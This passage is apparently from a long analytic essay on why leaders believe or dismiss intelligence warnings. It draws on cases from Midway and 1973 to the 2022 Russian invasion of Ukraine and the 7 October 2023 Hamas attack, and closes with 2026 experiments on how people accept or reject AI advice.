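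Warnings may also not need to be as precise as Dahl's theory implies, at least for limiting the damage. King Hussein's warning in September 1973 gave no date, but it led Dayan to send the tanks that helped save the Golan.

### Grading a warning in three parts

Ikani objects to classing warnings as either successes or failures, and instead grades them separately on analysis, process (delivery) and political reception. The scale has five steps, from full success to complete failure. A warning can count as a full success even if the attack goes ahead, provided that leaders received it in time, understood it and seriously considered what to do. Ikani applies this typology to three cases.

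| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| EU warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, intelligence agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic Party's computers. An FBI agent called the party's switchboard and was transferred to a general help desk, and the party did not cooperate fully until nine months later. In the Crimean case, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministries warned their colleagues directly, but other officials discounted the warnings because the two ministries had a reputation as hawks on Russia.

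Improving a warning in one way can make it worse in another. Analysts who hurry to deliver a warning have less time to check it, and those who simplify it to persuade a leader may make it less accurate. Keeping evidence secret can also make a warning less clear. In 2016 American agencies wanted to keep their evidence of Russian hacking classified, so in July the director of national intelligence was still saying publicly that they were unsure who was responsible.

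Nimitz faced the same choice over secrecy. When Emmons first challenged the plan to defend Midway, he had not seen the intelligence behind it. Nimitz then began sending him reports. But sharing secrets widely was risky. A reporter obtained one of Nimitz's estimates of the Japanese force, and the Chicago Tribune published its contents on 7 June. Safford attributes Japan's change of code in August to the publicity around the government's attempt to prosecute over the article.

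Ikani judged these grades after the event, so hindsight can still bias them. But they make it harder to reduce a mixed record to one word. Midway would get high marks for Nimitz's response and much lower ones for Theobald's, though both had intelligence from the same codebreakers.

### What the believers had in common

The leaders who believed accurate warnings could usually check something for themselves. The water message let officers who knew nothing about codes see that Rochefort was right about AF. Stalin could see each week whether Japan had attacked, and because the divisions moved over several months, he could have stopped sending them if it had. The Israelis had less evidence when they accepted the report of 12 October.

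Their advisers had also been right recently. Layton and Rochefort had predicted the Japanese move into the Coral Sea, Sorge had warned of the German invasion, and the Mossad chief had brought the warning on the morning the 1973 war began. But advisers with good records do not always persuade. Emmons doubted Layton and Rochefort until the Battle of Midway proved them right, and then apologised to Nimitz.

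Acting on the warning carried acceptable risks in each case. Nimitz's carriers could cover Hawaii as well as Midway, and Israel had already called up its reserves by 12 October. In June 1941, by contrast, Stalin believed that mobilising might start the war he was trying to delay.

Each of these leaders had also seen a recent disaster. The National WWII Museum says that Rochefort felt responsible for missing the attack on Pearl Harbor, and his unit worked day and night afterwards. But a shock can make people expect the last attack to be repeated, as Emmons did when he insisted that the Japanese were returning to Oahu. The shock can also wear off, especially after a success. MacArthur had been surprised in June 1950, but he had since landed successfully at Inchon when he dismissed the signs of Chinese intervention. Rovner suggests that "victory fever" of this kind came before the worst mistakes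 of Stalin, MacArthur and Zeira.

These conditions make leaders more likely to believe an adviser, whether or not the adviser is right. Zeira also had a good record after the spring of 1973 passed without war, and accepting his advice again in October had no downside until the war began.

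## Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

Scholars built most theories of surprise attack on wars that ended before 1974. Two recent attacks provide new cases for testing those theories. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after the United States and Britain had warned of it for nearly four months. Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, more than a year after Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed version of its plan.

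### What the Americans and British knew

The fullest account of the warnings to Ukraine is The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), which the Taipei Times reprinted. It draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. Many of them spoke anonymously, and some were explaining their own mistakes.

Russian troops had already massed near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. American intelligence suggested that President Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action, so President Joe Biden called him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than the Americans expected, and a day later the Russian army said its exercises were over. The summit offer seemed to have worked, but some CIA analysts later concluded that Putin had probably decided to invade in the first half of 2020. If so, the invasion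 had only been delayed, and a similar delay had misled Israel in 1973.

Russia resumed its build-up in September. In the spring, American analysts had thought Russia might annex the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine or, at most, seize a land corridor to Crimea. New intelligence suggested that Putin wanted to take Kyiv. In November Biden sent William Burns, the CIA director, to Moscow to warn of the consequences, and Burns came back thinking Putin would invade.

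The evidence probably came from sources other than a spy close to Putin. Commercial satellites showed tens of thousands of troops moving towards the border. Intercepted military messages never mentioned an invasion, but some concerned actions that made little sense without one. Pro-Russian groups were making preparations inside Ukraine, and Russia had started a programme to enlarge its reserves. By January 2022 the Americans had learned that Russian troops would attack from several directions, including Belarus, and land at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv. They also knew of a plan to assassinate President Volodymyr Zelensky and lists of Ukrainians to intern or execute.

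By December the two governments had a fairly clear picture of the war plan, but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. The army on the border could still have been there to extract concessions, the explanation Stalin had favoured in 1941. The visible troops fitted a bluff as well as an invasion, but the secret lists were harder to explain as a bluff, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. The Americans took most care to hide the sources of their most sensitive intelligence, so the evidence that best distinguished war from bluff was also the hardest for anyone else to check.

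Publishing the details did not always help. In January Britain announced that Russia wanted to install Yevhen Murayev, a little-known former member of parliament, as Ukraine's prime minister. Many people found this too absurd to believe.

### Why Kyiv did not prepare

The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, sent memos to Kyiv at the end of October 2021. In mid-November Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, told Zelensky that an invasion was coming and only its timing was uncertain. He said, "You can't fatten up a pig on market day," and urged Zelensky to start preparing.

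Zelensky feared that public talk of war would cause a panic and make the country collapse before Russia attacked. He suspected that this was Putin's real plan. In November he sent a senior security official on a secret mission to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to pressure Russia. In January he told Ukrainians in a video not to rush out to buy food and matches.

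Fear of panic explains why Zelensky reassured the public, but not why he made so few preparations in private. He seems not to have believed the warning. Several Ukrainian sources said that Andriy Yermak, his chief of staff, had convinced him that Russia preferred operations it could deny and would not break with the West by invading openly. Yermak often spoke to Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff. If Kozak reassured Yermak, he was probably sincere, because Putin had hidden the plan from Kozak too. Kozak realised that Putin meant to attack only three days before the invasion, and told him it would be a disaster. Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, had misled Stalin in the same way.

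Meanwhile, French and German officials were telling Zelensky that the American and British warnings were nonsense, so he could find support for whichever view he preferred.

In the second week of February, Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message from a Chechen commander in Belarus saying his men would soon be in Kyiv. According to one well-informed source, Zelensky heard the recording and remained unconvinced. A senior official recalled that many colleagues were uneasy but decided that "the safest thing was to agree with the president". These officials did not risk execution, as Stalin's had, which suggests that leaders can silence doubts without terror.

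General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the commander-in-chief, wanted martial law, because without it any large troop movement was illegal. The national security council rejected it on 22 February and chose a milder state of emergency. Some officers prepared anyway. Army commanders held table-top exercises, and military intelligence officers rented safe houses around Kyiv on the pretext of a training exercise. On the last evening before the invasion, the army mined the seabed off Odesa and moved some units, although its commanders knew they might face prosecution if no attack came.

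Zaluzhnyi still thinks Ukraine should have introduced martial law in January, or in February at the latest, but a general in Ukrainian military intelligence argues that if Zelensky had told everyone to prepare, millions would have fled and the country would probably have fallen. Nobody can settle this, because Ukraine tried only one of the two policies. The general's argument applies only to a public alarm, however. It does not justify having no plan for moving the president to safety, a gap that CIA officers repeatedly raised with a Ukrainian colleague in Washington.

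### Why Paris and Berlin expected a bluff

In mid-November 2021 Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the intelligence chiefs of the NATO countries in Brussels. The head of MI6 supported her, but most of the others were sceptical. Some feared that a strong response would provoke the Russian invasion she described. British support was also weaker confirmation than it might have been, because Britain had seen most of the American intelligence, although it also had channels of its own.

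Biden ordered his officials to share as much intelligence as they could. One European official remembered receiving classified briefings and then reading the same information in the New York Times a few hours later. Churchill could not share nearly this much with Stalin in 1941.

Many Europeans also remembered that in 2003 the United States and Britain had justified invading Iraq with intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. One European foreign minister told Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, "back then I was one of those who believed you." The minister accepted that the Americans had warned Europe in 2022, but complained that they had asked their allies to take their word for it.

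Even moderate distrust can greatly weaken a warning of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a European official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of invasion and then receives an American report about the lists of Ukrainians to execute. If the Americans are reliable, there is a 40 per cent chance of such a report if an invasion is coming and a 2 per cent chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 20, and the official's estimate rises to 69 per cent. Now suppose the official also sees a 30 per cent chance that the Americans are slanting their intelligence, in which case they would be 40 per cent likely to produce the report whether or not an invasion was coming. The probability of the report without an invasion becomes

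$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.134$$

The likelihood ratio falls to about 3, and the official's estimate rises only to 25 per cent. Further reports of the same kind cannot raise it above 27 per cent, however many arrive, because a government that slants one report can slant the rest. To go higher, the official needs evidence from another source or a reason to trust the Americans more.

The memory of Iraq was a fair reason to be wary of secret sources, but not to discount troops that anyone could see on commercial satellite photographs. The situations also differed because in 2003 the American government was arguing for a war it wanted to start.

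In *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine*, Bayoumi links the disbelief to the earlier deception over Iraq. Iraq was probably not the main cause in Paris, though. Etienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador to Ukraine, said France had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. A British defence intelligence official thought the French and Germans had started by asking why Putin would invade, and the British by asking why he wouldn't.

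President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Olaf Scholz of Germany also hoped to talk Putin out of an attack, and both went to Moscow in February. Macron came back saying Putin had assured him he would not escalate. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, later said some of Britain's closest friends were still heavily invested in their own diplomacy. The French and German services eventually accepted that some military action was possible, but they rejected the idea of an attack on Kyiv until the invasion began, when Russian missiles woke the French ambassador.

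### The sceptics were right about the army

The European services had serious military reasons to doubt that Russia would launch a full invasion. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would fight. The Europeans thought this hopelessly optimistic, but even 10 per cent was about four million people, and they judged the Russian force far too small to deal with that many. Polish intelligence reported that the troops in Belarus, who would have to take Kyiv, were mostly new recruits short of ammunition, fuel and training. The Poles thought these troops were there to distract Ukraine from a smaller attack in the Donbas.

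The Europeans were right about the Russian army, which failed to take Kyiv. The Americans and British had predicted the invasion, but they wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and they planned to support a partisan movement against the occupiers. They had learned a great deal about Russia's plans but relied too much on the Russian army's own estimates of its strength.

This mistake affected what the Americans did for Ukraine. Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's defence minister, asked for more and better weapons at the Pentagon in November 2021, and they refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, whom people pity but won't buy expensive medicine for. If Zelensky had believed everything the Americans told him, he would also have believed that his army was about to collapse. He would have been right to accept their warning of an invasion but doubt their prediction of a collapse.

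The Europeans went wrong when they assumed that Putin could see what they saw. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that an invasion would fail, and believes that Putin will invade only if he expects to win. If Putin's judgment is always correct, the chance of an invasion is at most 10 per cent. But suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that Putin will expect a doomed invasion to succeed. The chance that he expects to win is then

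$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.46$$

An analyst who is sure that an invasion would fail still has to take the threat seriously, because the leader planning it may not realize this. Piotr Krawczyk, the head of Polish foreign intelligence, had assumed that Russia's spies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his troops. But Putin had limited the planning to a tiny circle, which protected the secret and excluded people who might have corrected him.

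Poland changed its mind in the last two weeks before the attack, partly because of new intelligence about the Russian troops in Belarus. Poland had good sources in Belarus, so it probably depended less on American assurances than France and Germany did.

### The plan Israel called Jericho Wall

On the morning of 7 October 2023, several thousand Hamas fighters crossed into Israel in more than 100 places while Hamas fired over 4,000 rockets. According to Stein's *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), the fighters used cheap drones to disable the border's surveillance and warning systems, and overran more than 22 villages and the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which was responsible for that border. They killed more than 1,200 people and took more than 200 hostages.

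Israeli intelligence first found a rough version of the plan in 2018. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of this version. In the spring of 2022 Israel obtained a detailed version, which it code-named Jericho Wall. The detailed version ran to 40 pages, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). It described a rocket barrage, drone strikes on the border cameras, and gunmen on motorcycles and paragliders who would capture bases and villages. It gave no date, but intelligence officers understood that Hamas meant to attack on a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, when fewer soldiers would be on guard.

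In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer briefed senior officers on what he called Hamas's mass invasion plan, and described it as the gravest threat the army faced in defending Israel. Most senior officers thought the plan showed what kind of force Hamas hoped to build, and that Hamas was not close to carrying it out. The army's operations directorate discussed the plan only twice that year. In November a Southern Command document of about 60 pages devoted a single page to a possible large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

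Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of Hamas's attack plan only after the war began. Some senior officers who studied the plan were never told that its core dated from 2018. Sources familiar with the discussions told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its officers had known how long Hamas had been working on it. That seems plausible, because a plan developed over five years is less likely to be a fantasy.

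Officers dismissed the plan because they believed Israel had deterred Hamas and Hamas was too weak for such an attack. Their main evidence for deterrence was that Hamas had stayed out of two short rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023. But a group saving its strength for a surprise attack would also have stayed out. The evidence therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, although Israeli leaders treated it as strong support for their view.

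There were better grounds for doubt, since Hamas had never done anything on this scale and an Israeli invasion in response would obviously ruin Gaza. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew up the plan, opposed carrying it out because of the destruction it would bring to Gaza. He lost his post after disagreeing with Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the leaders who ordered the attack. An Israeli analyst who thought the plan made no sense for Hamas would have agreed with Saad, but would have been wrong to conclude that Sinwar would not attack.

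### The sergeant and the lookouts

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, compared Hamas's training exercises with the plan. The public knows her only as V. She concluded that Hamas had forces that had practised the attack and could carry it out when the order came. In an email shortly before the attack, she took an image from the biblical prophet Ezekiel, writing that it was a blast on the horn because "the sword is coming". (Stein attributes this email to a lookout on the border, but Hanauer and Connell identify the sender as V.)

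V. did not know when Hamas would attack. She wrote in her email that Israel would probably get no warning in time to prevent the attack, and should therefore work out how to limit the damage. This was a strategic warning, with sensible advice for anyone who doubted that a tactical warning would follow. Hanauer and Connell overstate the case when they say that Israel had plenty of both kinds of warning. One Shin Bet source in Gaza did report that an attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur, in late September, but the agency's managers set the report aside.

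The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the division's intelligence officer, told V. that she was describing a "completely imaginary scenario". When she warned again at the end of September, he said a raid was unlikely and put off the discussion until after the holiday of Sukkot. Hamas attacked on Simchat Torah, the festival that ends the holiday season.

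Amidror disputes this account in court documents described by Ganot (2026), in *'Targeted killing'*. He says that he ordered the analysis of the exercises himself, and that the email held against him was part of an early discussion, before V. had circulated her full findings. He says he was trying to separate what Hamas could really do from training meant to impress people or motivate its fighters. He also quotes a message he wrote saying there was "quite a lot of gold here to mine". The question he describes was reasonable. His messages show that he was interested in V.'s work, but they don't show that he thought an attack was close or explain why the discussion could wait. The army has since discharged him, and its chief of staff has given V. a certificate for intellectual courage.

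The lookouts, mostly young women who watched the border through cameras, had also noticed that Hamas had begun flying drones near the fence every day. About six weeks before the attack, they saw that Hamas had built an exact replica of an Israeli armed observation post and was practising drone attacks on it. One lookout later said that nobody thought to accept "the opinion of some spotters" when intelligence officers disagreed. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from women.

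Officers paid some attention to the training. On 19 September the Gaza Division distributed a report on Hamas units practising raids and hostage-taking. Around Yom Kippur, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited attack so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but Southern Command raised its readiness and extra battalions went to the border. No attack came that week. By the morning of 7 October, only a few companies were guarding the border.

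### What reached the prime minister

Netanyahu received more general warnings in 2023. His government was trying to weaken the courts, hundreds of thousands of Israelis were protesting, and more than 10,000 reservists were threatening to stop reporting for duty. Army intelligence reported to him that Israel's enemies saw that summer as a historic weak point. Stein argues that Netanyahu discounted these warnings because accepting them would have meant giving up his political programme.

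Stein makes a similar argument about Gaza. Netanyahu had let Qatar send large sums there, partly because Hamas rule in Gaza weakened the rival Palestinian Authority in the West Bank and made a Palestinian state less likely. His far-right partners cared mainly about the West Bank. None of them had any reason to question officers who said that Hamas wanted calm. Psychological explanations leave out these political motives, but politics cannot be the whole cause, because the intelligence services were already telling Netanyahu what he wanted to hear about Hamas. The warnings about national weakness did not predict an invasion from Gaza, and a prime minister could suspect officers of using them to help the protesters.

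Two foreign governments may have warned Netanyahu more directly. Egyptian officials said after the attack that their intelligence minister, Abbas Kamel, had called him ten days before it to say that Hamas was likely to do something unusual and terrible. Netanyahu's office denied that the two had spoken since his government took office. In September 2026 the newspaper Haaretz reported that the president of the United Arab Emirates had also warned him. Netanyahu denied this too and threatened to sue.

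Hanauer and Connell treat the foreign warnings as established, but the Egyptian and Emirati claims are both still disputed. Egypt had reason to appear well informed after the attack, and Netanyahu had reason to deny being warned. Even in the Egyptian version, the message gave no day or place. King Hussein's warning in 1973 was also vague, yet Golda Meir telephoned her defence minister about it the same night.

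### The night of 6 October

Israeli intelligence noticed unusual activity in Gaza on the evening before the attack, including Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards. According to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, nobody told Major General Shlomi Binder, the army's head of operations, until a Shin Bet officer called him about five hours later, at 2.30 a.m. Binder ordered two drones to look at the area, but one malfunctioned and the other took off too late. Nothing he heard sounded urgent, so he scheduled a general staff assessment for 8.30 a.m., but Hamas attacked at about 6.30.

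Binder had never heard of Jericho Wall. His staff had briefed him on a different scenario, in which at most 70 attackers would cross the border at two points. This affected how much risk he could reasonably accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waking and arming every post on the border does 1 unit of harm, but would avert 10 units in a raid by 70 men or 500 in an invasion by thousands. Doing so is then worthwhile when the chance of a raid is above 10 per cent, or the chance of an invasion is above 0.2 per cent. An officer who saw a 3 per cent chance of an attack that night should have waited for morning if he feared a raid, but woken everybody if he feared an invasion.

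Binder has argued that a full assessment during the night would not have changed the outcome. That may be true of a meeting in Tel Aviv, but the argument is less convincing for an order to the troops on the border, which could have given them several hours to prepare.

### What the inquiries have found so far

The Shin Bet published a summary of its own inquiry in March 2025. The agency accepted that it had failed to give warning, but also blamed government policy, including the Qatari money that had helped Hamas arm.

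Later that year a panel of experts under the retired general Sami Turgeman reported on the army's internal investigations. It had reviewed 25 of them and interviewed about 80 officials. As Israel National News reports, the panel named six main causes:

1. The army's idea of the threat from Hamas did not match reality.
2. Intelligence officers misunderstood the threat and gave no adequate warning.
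3. The army failed to deal with the Jericho Wall plan.
4. Its organisational and operational culture was flawed.
5. Its defences did not match even the threats it had defined.
6. Commanders made poor decisions and deployed their forces badly on the night before the attack.

The panel found that Israeli units had gathered high-quality intelligence which, with professional analysis, could have led to an alert. This supports Wohlstetter's view of surprise more than Kahn's. Unlike the Americans in 1941, the Israelis had the enemy's plan and reports of rehearsals for it.

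The panel also said nobody had properly investigated how the army handled Jericho Wall. Another retired general, Roni Numa, has been examining this. In July 2026 he said his team was still trying to understand why Israel had failed to grasp plans that lay "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, according to Israel National News. He was shocked to learn that some people in intelligence units had believed speech-to-text software could replace soldiers who understood Arabic and the culture of the people they were listening to.

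Neither general's mandate covered politicians, and Israel still has no state commission of inquiry. Netanyahu promised answers in October 2023 but later insisted that the coalition and the opposition should each choose part of the commission (Yonatan, 2026, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*). His coalition's bill for a six-member committee passed its first reading in July 2026 while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

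Elections in October 2026 changed the balance in parliament. On 25 November, members voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill to create an independent five-member commission, as The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports. The bill must pass three more votes to become law, and the commission would then have a year to produce an interim report. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission published its first findings within six months. Until such a commission can question ministers and see their papers, any account of what Netanyahu knew will depend heavily on leaks and on people defending themselves.

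### Fifty years after 1973

Hamas attacked one day after the fiftieth anniversary of the Yom Kippur War. Before both attacks, Israel had the enemy's plan, watched the enemy rehearse it, and relied on a belief about the enemy's intentions that a long quiet period seemed to confirm. But dissent reached much more senior officials in 1973.

| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aman's leaders | Thought war unlikely until the last morning | Thought Israel had deterred Hamas |
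| Other intelligence chiefs | The Mossad's chief brought a firm warning | The Shin Bet's chief agreed that Hamas wanted calm |
| Main dissenters | Heads of naval and Northern Command intelligence, Aman's Jordan desk, a lieutenant | A few non-commissioned officers, the border lookouts |
| Political leaders | Met repeatedly and reinforced the Golan | Agreed ten days earlier that Hamas wanted no escalation |
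| Time between a firm warning and the attack | About ten hours | None |

Bar-Joseph makes the same comparison in *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026). He says that many people in Aman saw the danger in 1973 but its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Testimony to Numa's committee supports this account of 2023, as it indicates that only two or three fairly junior intelligence officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

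Israel's main reforms after 1973 were of little use against a mistake that nearly everyone shared. Competing assessments and a devil's advocate unit can stop one confident chief from suppressing dissent, but in 2023 the other agencies mostly agreed with Aman. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams to challenge accepted views, but at the end of September they concluded that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want escalation. This episode supports Betts's 1978 warning that new procedures would not cure mistaken beliefs.

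Israelis had also spent those fifty years studying a war against states. Their intelligence services concentrated on Iran and on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and saw Hamas as a second-rate force. In Gaza they looked mainly for rockets and bombing targets. They had few human sources there, and the army had closed the unit that followed public statements and social media. These choices were defensible, since Hezbollah was far better armed, but they left Israel with little evidence that could contradict its view of Hamas.

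Technology made the border seem safe. Israel had given the fence a billion-dollar upgrade in 2021, according to Arab News, and soldiers watched it through cameras day and night. Hamas began its 2023 attack by destroying the cameras. Israel's leaders had similarly trusted the "special means" in 1973, but those devices were off.

Studying 1973 may even have made Israelis more confident. Milshtein recalls senior defence officials saying in speeches for the fiftieth anniversary that intelligence work and ways of thinking had fundamentally changed. Nobody can measure how much this belief contributed to the surprise in 2023. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Can Israel Really learn from its Mistakes?* argues that Israel repeatedly fails to learn from such surprises, citing others such as the bombings of Jewish and Israeli targets in Buenos Aires in the 1990s. But it lists only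 failures, so it cannot show how often Israel learned something and prevented an attack.

Israeli officers also could not learn from the history which warning to believe. Someone who knew from Lieutenant Siman-Tov's case that junior officers are sometimes right would still have needed a reason to believe V. over the many people who disagreed with her. V. had given her superiors such a reason, because they could compare the exercises with the plan themselves.

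## How people respond to AI advice that contradicts them

The officers who doubted V. could have checked her reasoning by comparing Hamas's exercises with its plan, but people who get advice from an AI often see little more than its conclusion. Several experiments published in 2026 measured what people do when that conclusion contradicts their own.

People can reject AI advice that is correct or accept advice that is incorrect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 earlier experiments, calls these mistakes under-reliance and over-reliance. Researchers also call them algorithm aversion and automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the warship *Vincennes* as an example of under-reliance, because its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian plane as an airliner.

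### Guessing a stranger's age

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. Participants estimated the chance that the person in the photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their estimate. The AI was right 76.3 per cent of the time. Participants were right 61.8 per cent of the time before the advice and 66.2 per cent after it, so they would have gained about another ten percentage points by adopting every recommendation.

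Half of the participants knew from the start that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time and did better than most people. They revised their estimates about as much as the participants who didn't know this. When asked afterwards how accurate the AI had been, the informed group guessed 68 per cent on average and the other group guessed 67 per cent.

People who had been surer of their estimates changed them more when the AI contradicted them. Among participants who had put the chance at 10 per cent or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent. Among those at 90 per cent or more, it fell from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent. Those who had been only slightly on the wrong side of 50 per cent moved by about 8 points. When the AI agreed with people who were already nearly certain, their estimates barely changed.

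Bayes' rule implies different revisions. The AI recommended "Over 21" for 83 per cent of the people who were over 21 and 30 per cent of those who were under, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Given that recommendation, someone who had put the chance that a person was over 21 at 45 per cent should move to 69, but participants in that range reached only about 53. Someone who started at 2.5 per cent should move to just under 7, but participants moved to 32. The calculation is rough, because the AI and the participant saw the same photograph and the same features could mislead both. The large moves may also have been sensible, since many people who were nearly certain of a stranger's age were probably overconfident. The small moves in the middle are harder to defend, and they resemble those in the Michigan experiments, where people revised their odds of war too little.

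### Experts with two AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice.

The teams' own first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time. They missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. These error rates are low partly because the players often had no belief to defend. In about half the cases, they had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they then took an AI's answer 96 per cent of the time.

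Teams did much worse when one AI shared their mistake. Even though the other AI had the right answer, they missed it 64.5 per cent of the time. Zelensky was in a similar position in early 2022, when the Americans contradicted him and the French and Germans agreed with him. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answers more than 10 per cent of the time.

Gor and colleagues watched recordings of the games and found that decisions based on the confidence scores were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Players abandoned wrong answers more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. With practice, they also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed.

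In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without asking anyone, and teams could mute an AI they did not trust. Teams muted too late in 73 per cent of cases, usually by a little, and too early in 18 per cent, by almost ten questions on average. A few early errors could make a team give up on an AI that would have helped it.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and the advice was deliberately wrong half the time.

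The cadets were less easily misled than the public, switching to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues put the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent when they counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as practice scores. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing. The three-year gap between the surveys complicates the comparison with the public, though, because people became much more familiar with AI in that time.

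Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that whatever made the cadets harder to mislead did not make them more willing to accept good advice. Their conclusion may be true, but the figures are doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four ninths of all rounds came with AI advice, so the cadets should have received advice in about 524 easier rounds. Because the advice was right half the time at random, it should have contradicted the cadet in about 262 of those. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only contradictions, yet they report 516 rounds. They seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

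### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Leaders who hear too many warnings may stop listening, so an adviser might do better by speaking less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision, but withheld advice from the other group on two of the middle four. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

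Among the 30 per cent of people who rated themselves most financially expert, acceptance was 38.2 per cent with constant advice and 53.3 per cent with occasional silence. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4 and 68.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. How expert people thought they were predicted how they responded, but their actual accuracy did not.

The silences seem to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to take advice. Those who got constant advice did become less willing as the experiment went on, even though all of it was sound and nobody learned whether any answer was right. This looks like the cry-wolf syndrome, although there were no false alarms. Wolczynski and colleagues think the experts grew tired of weighing each recommendation against their own judgment, but estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

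The AI in this experiment withheld advice at random. A real system would withhold it when its confidence was low, as it might well be before a surprise attack, because such attacks are rare and attackers try to hide them. A leader could then mistake the system's silence for reassurance, as Dayan and Elazar did with the listening devices in 1973.

### Why curing one error can worsen the other

In a hypothetical case, an AI contradicts a leader 100 times and is right 70 times. If the leader cannot tell good advice from bad, they can only choose how often to follow the AI. Following it more often means rejecting less good advice but accepting more bad advice.

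| How the leader responds | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 40% of all the advice | 42 | 12 |
| Accepts 80% of all the advice | 14 | 24 |
| Accepts 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong | 14 | 6 |

Training that makes people warier of AI moves them from the second row towards the first, and a campaign to make them trust it does the reverse. The second row has fewer errors in total, but it is worse if accepting wrong advice does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. This could be true of advice to mobilise, if mobilising might start a war. People can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

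This has proved difficult. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, making people think a problem through for themselves helped, as did giving them a second opinion. Explanations often made people accept wrong advice more readily, and showing how uncertain the AI was had no clear effect. But a second opinion can endorse a mistake, as one AI did with the trivia teams.

A very accurate AI can make over-reliance worse. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people missed more of an automated system's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely find errors have little reason to keep checking for them.

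### From volunteers to heads of government

None of these participants had much to lose. The people judging faces could win a bonus of $6, and the cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit. A person loses nothing by changing an estimate of a stranger's age, whereas Stalin would have had to admit that his policy towards Germany had failed. The face experiment therefore does not show that leaders who are nearly certain will change their minds the most when an AI contradicts them.

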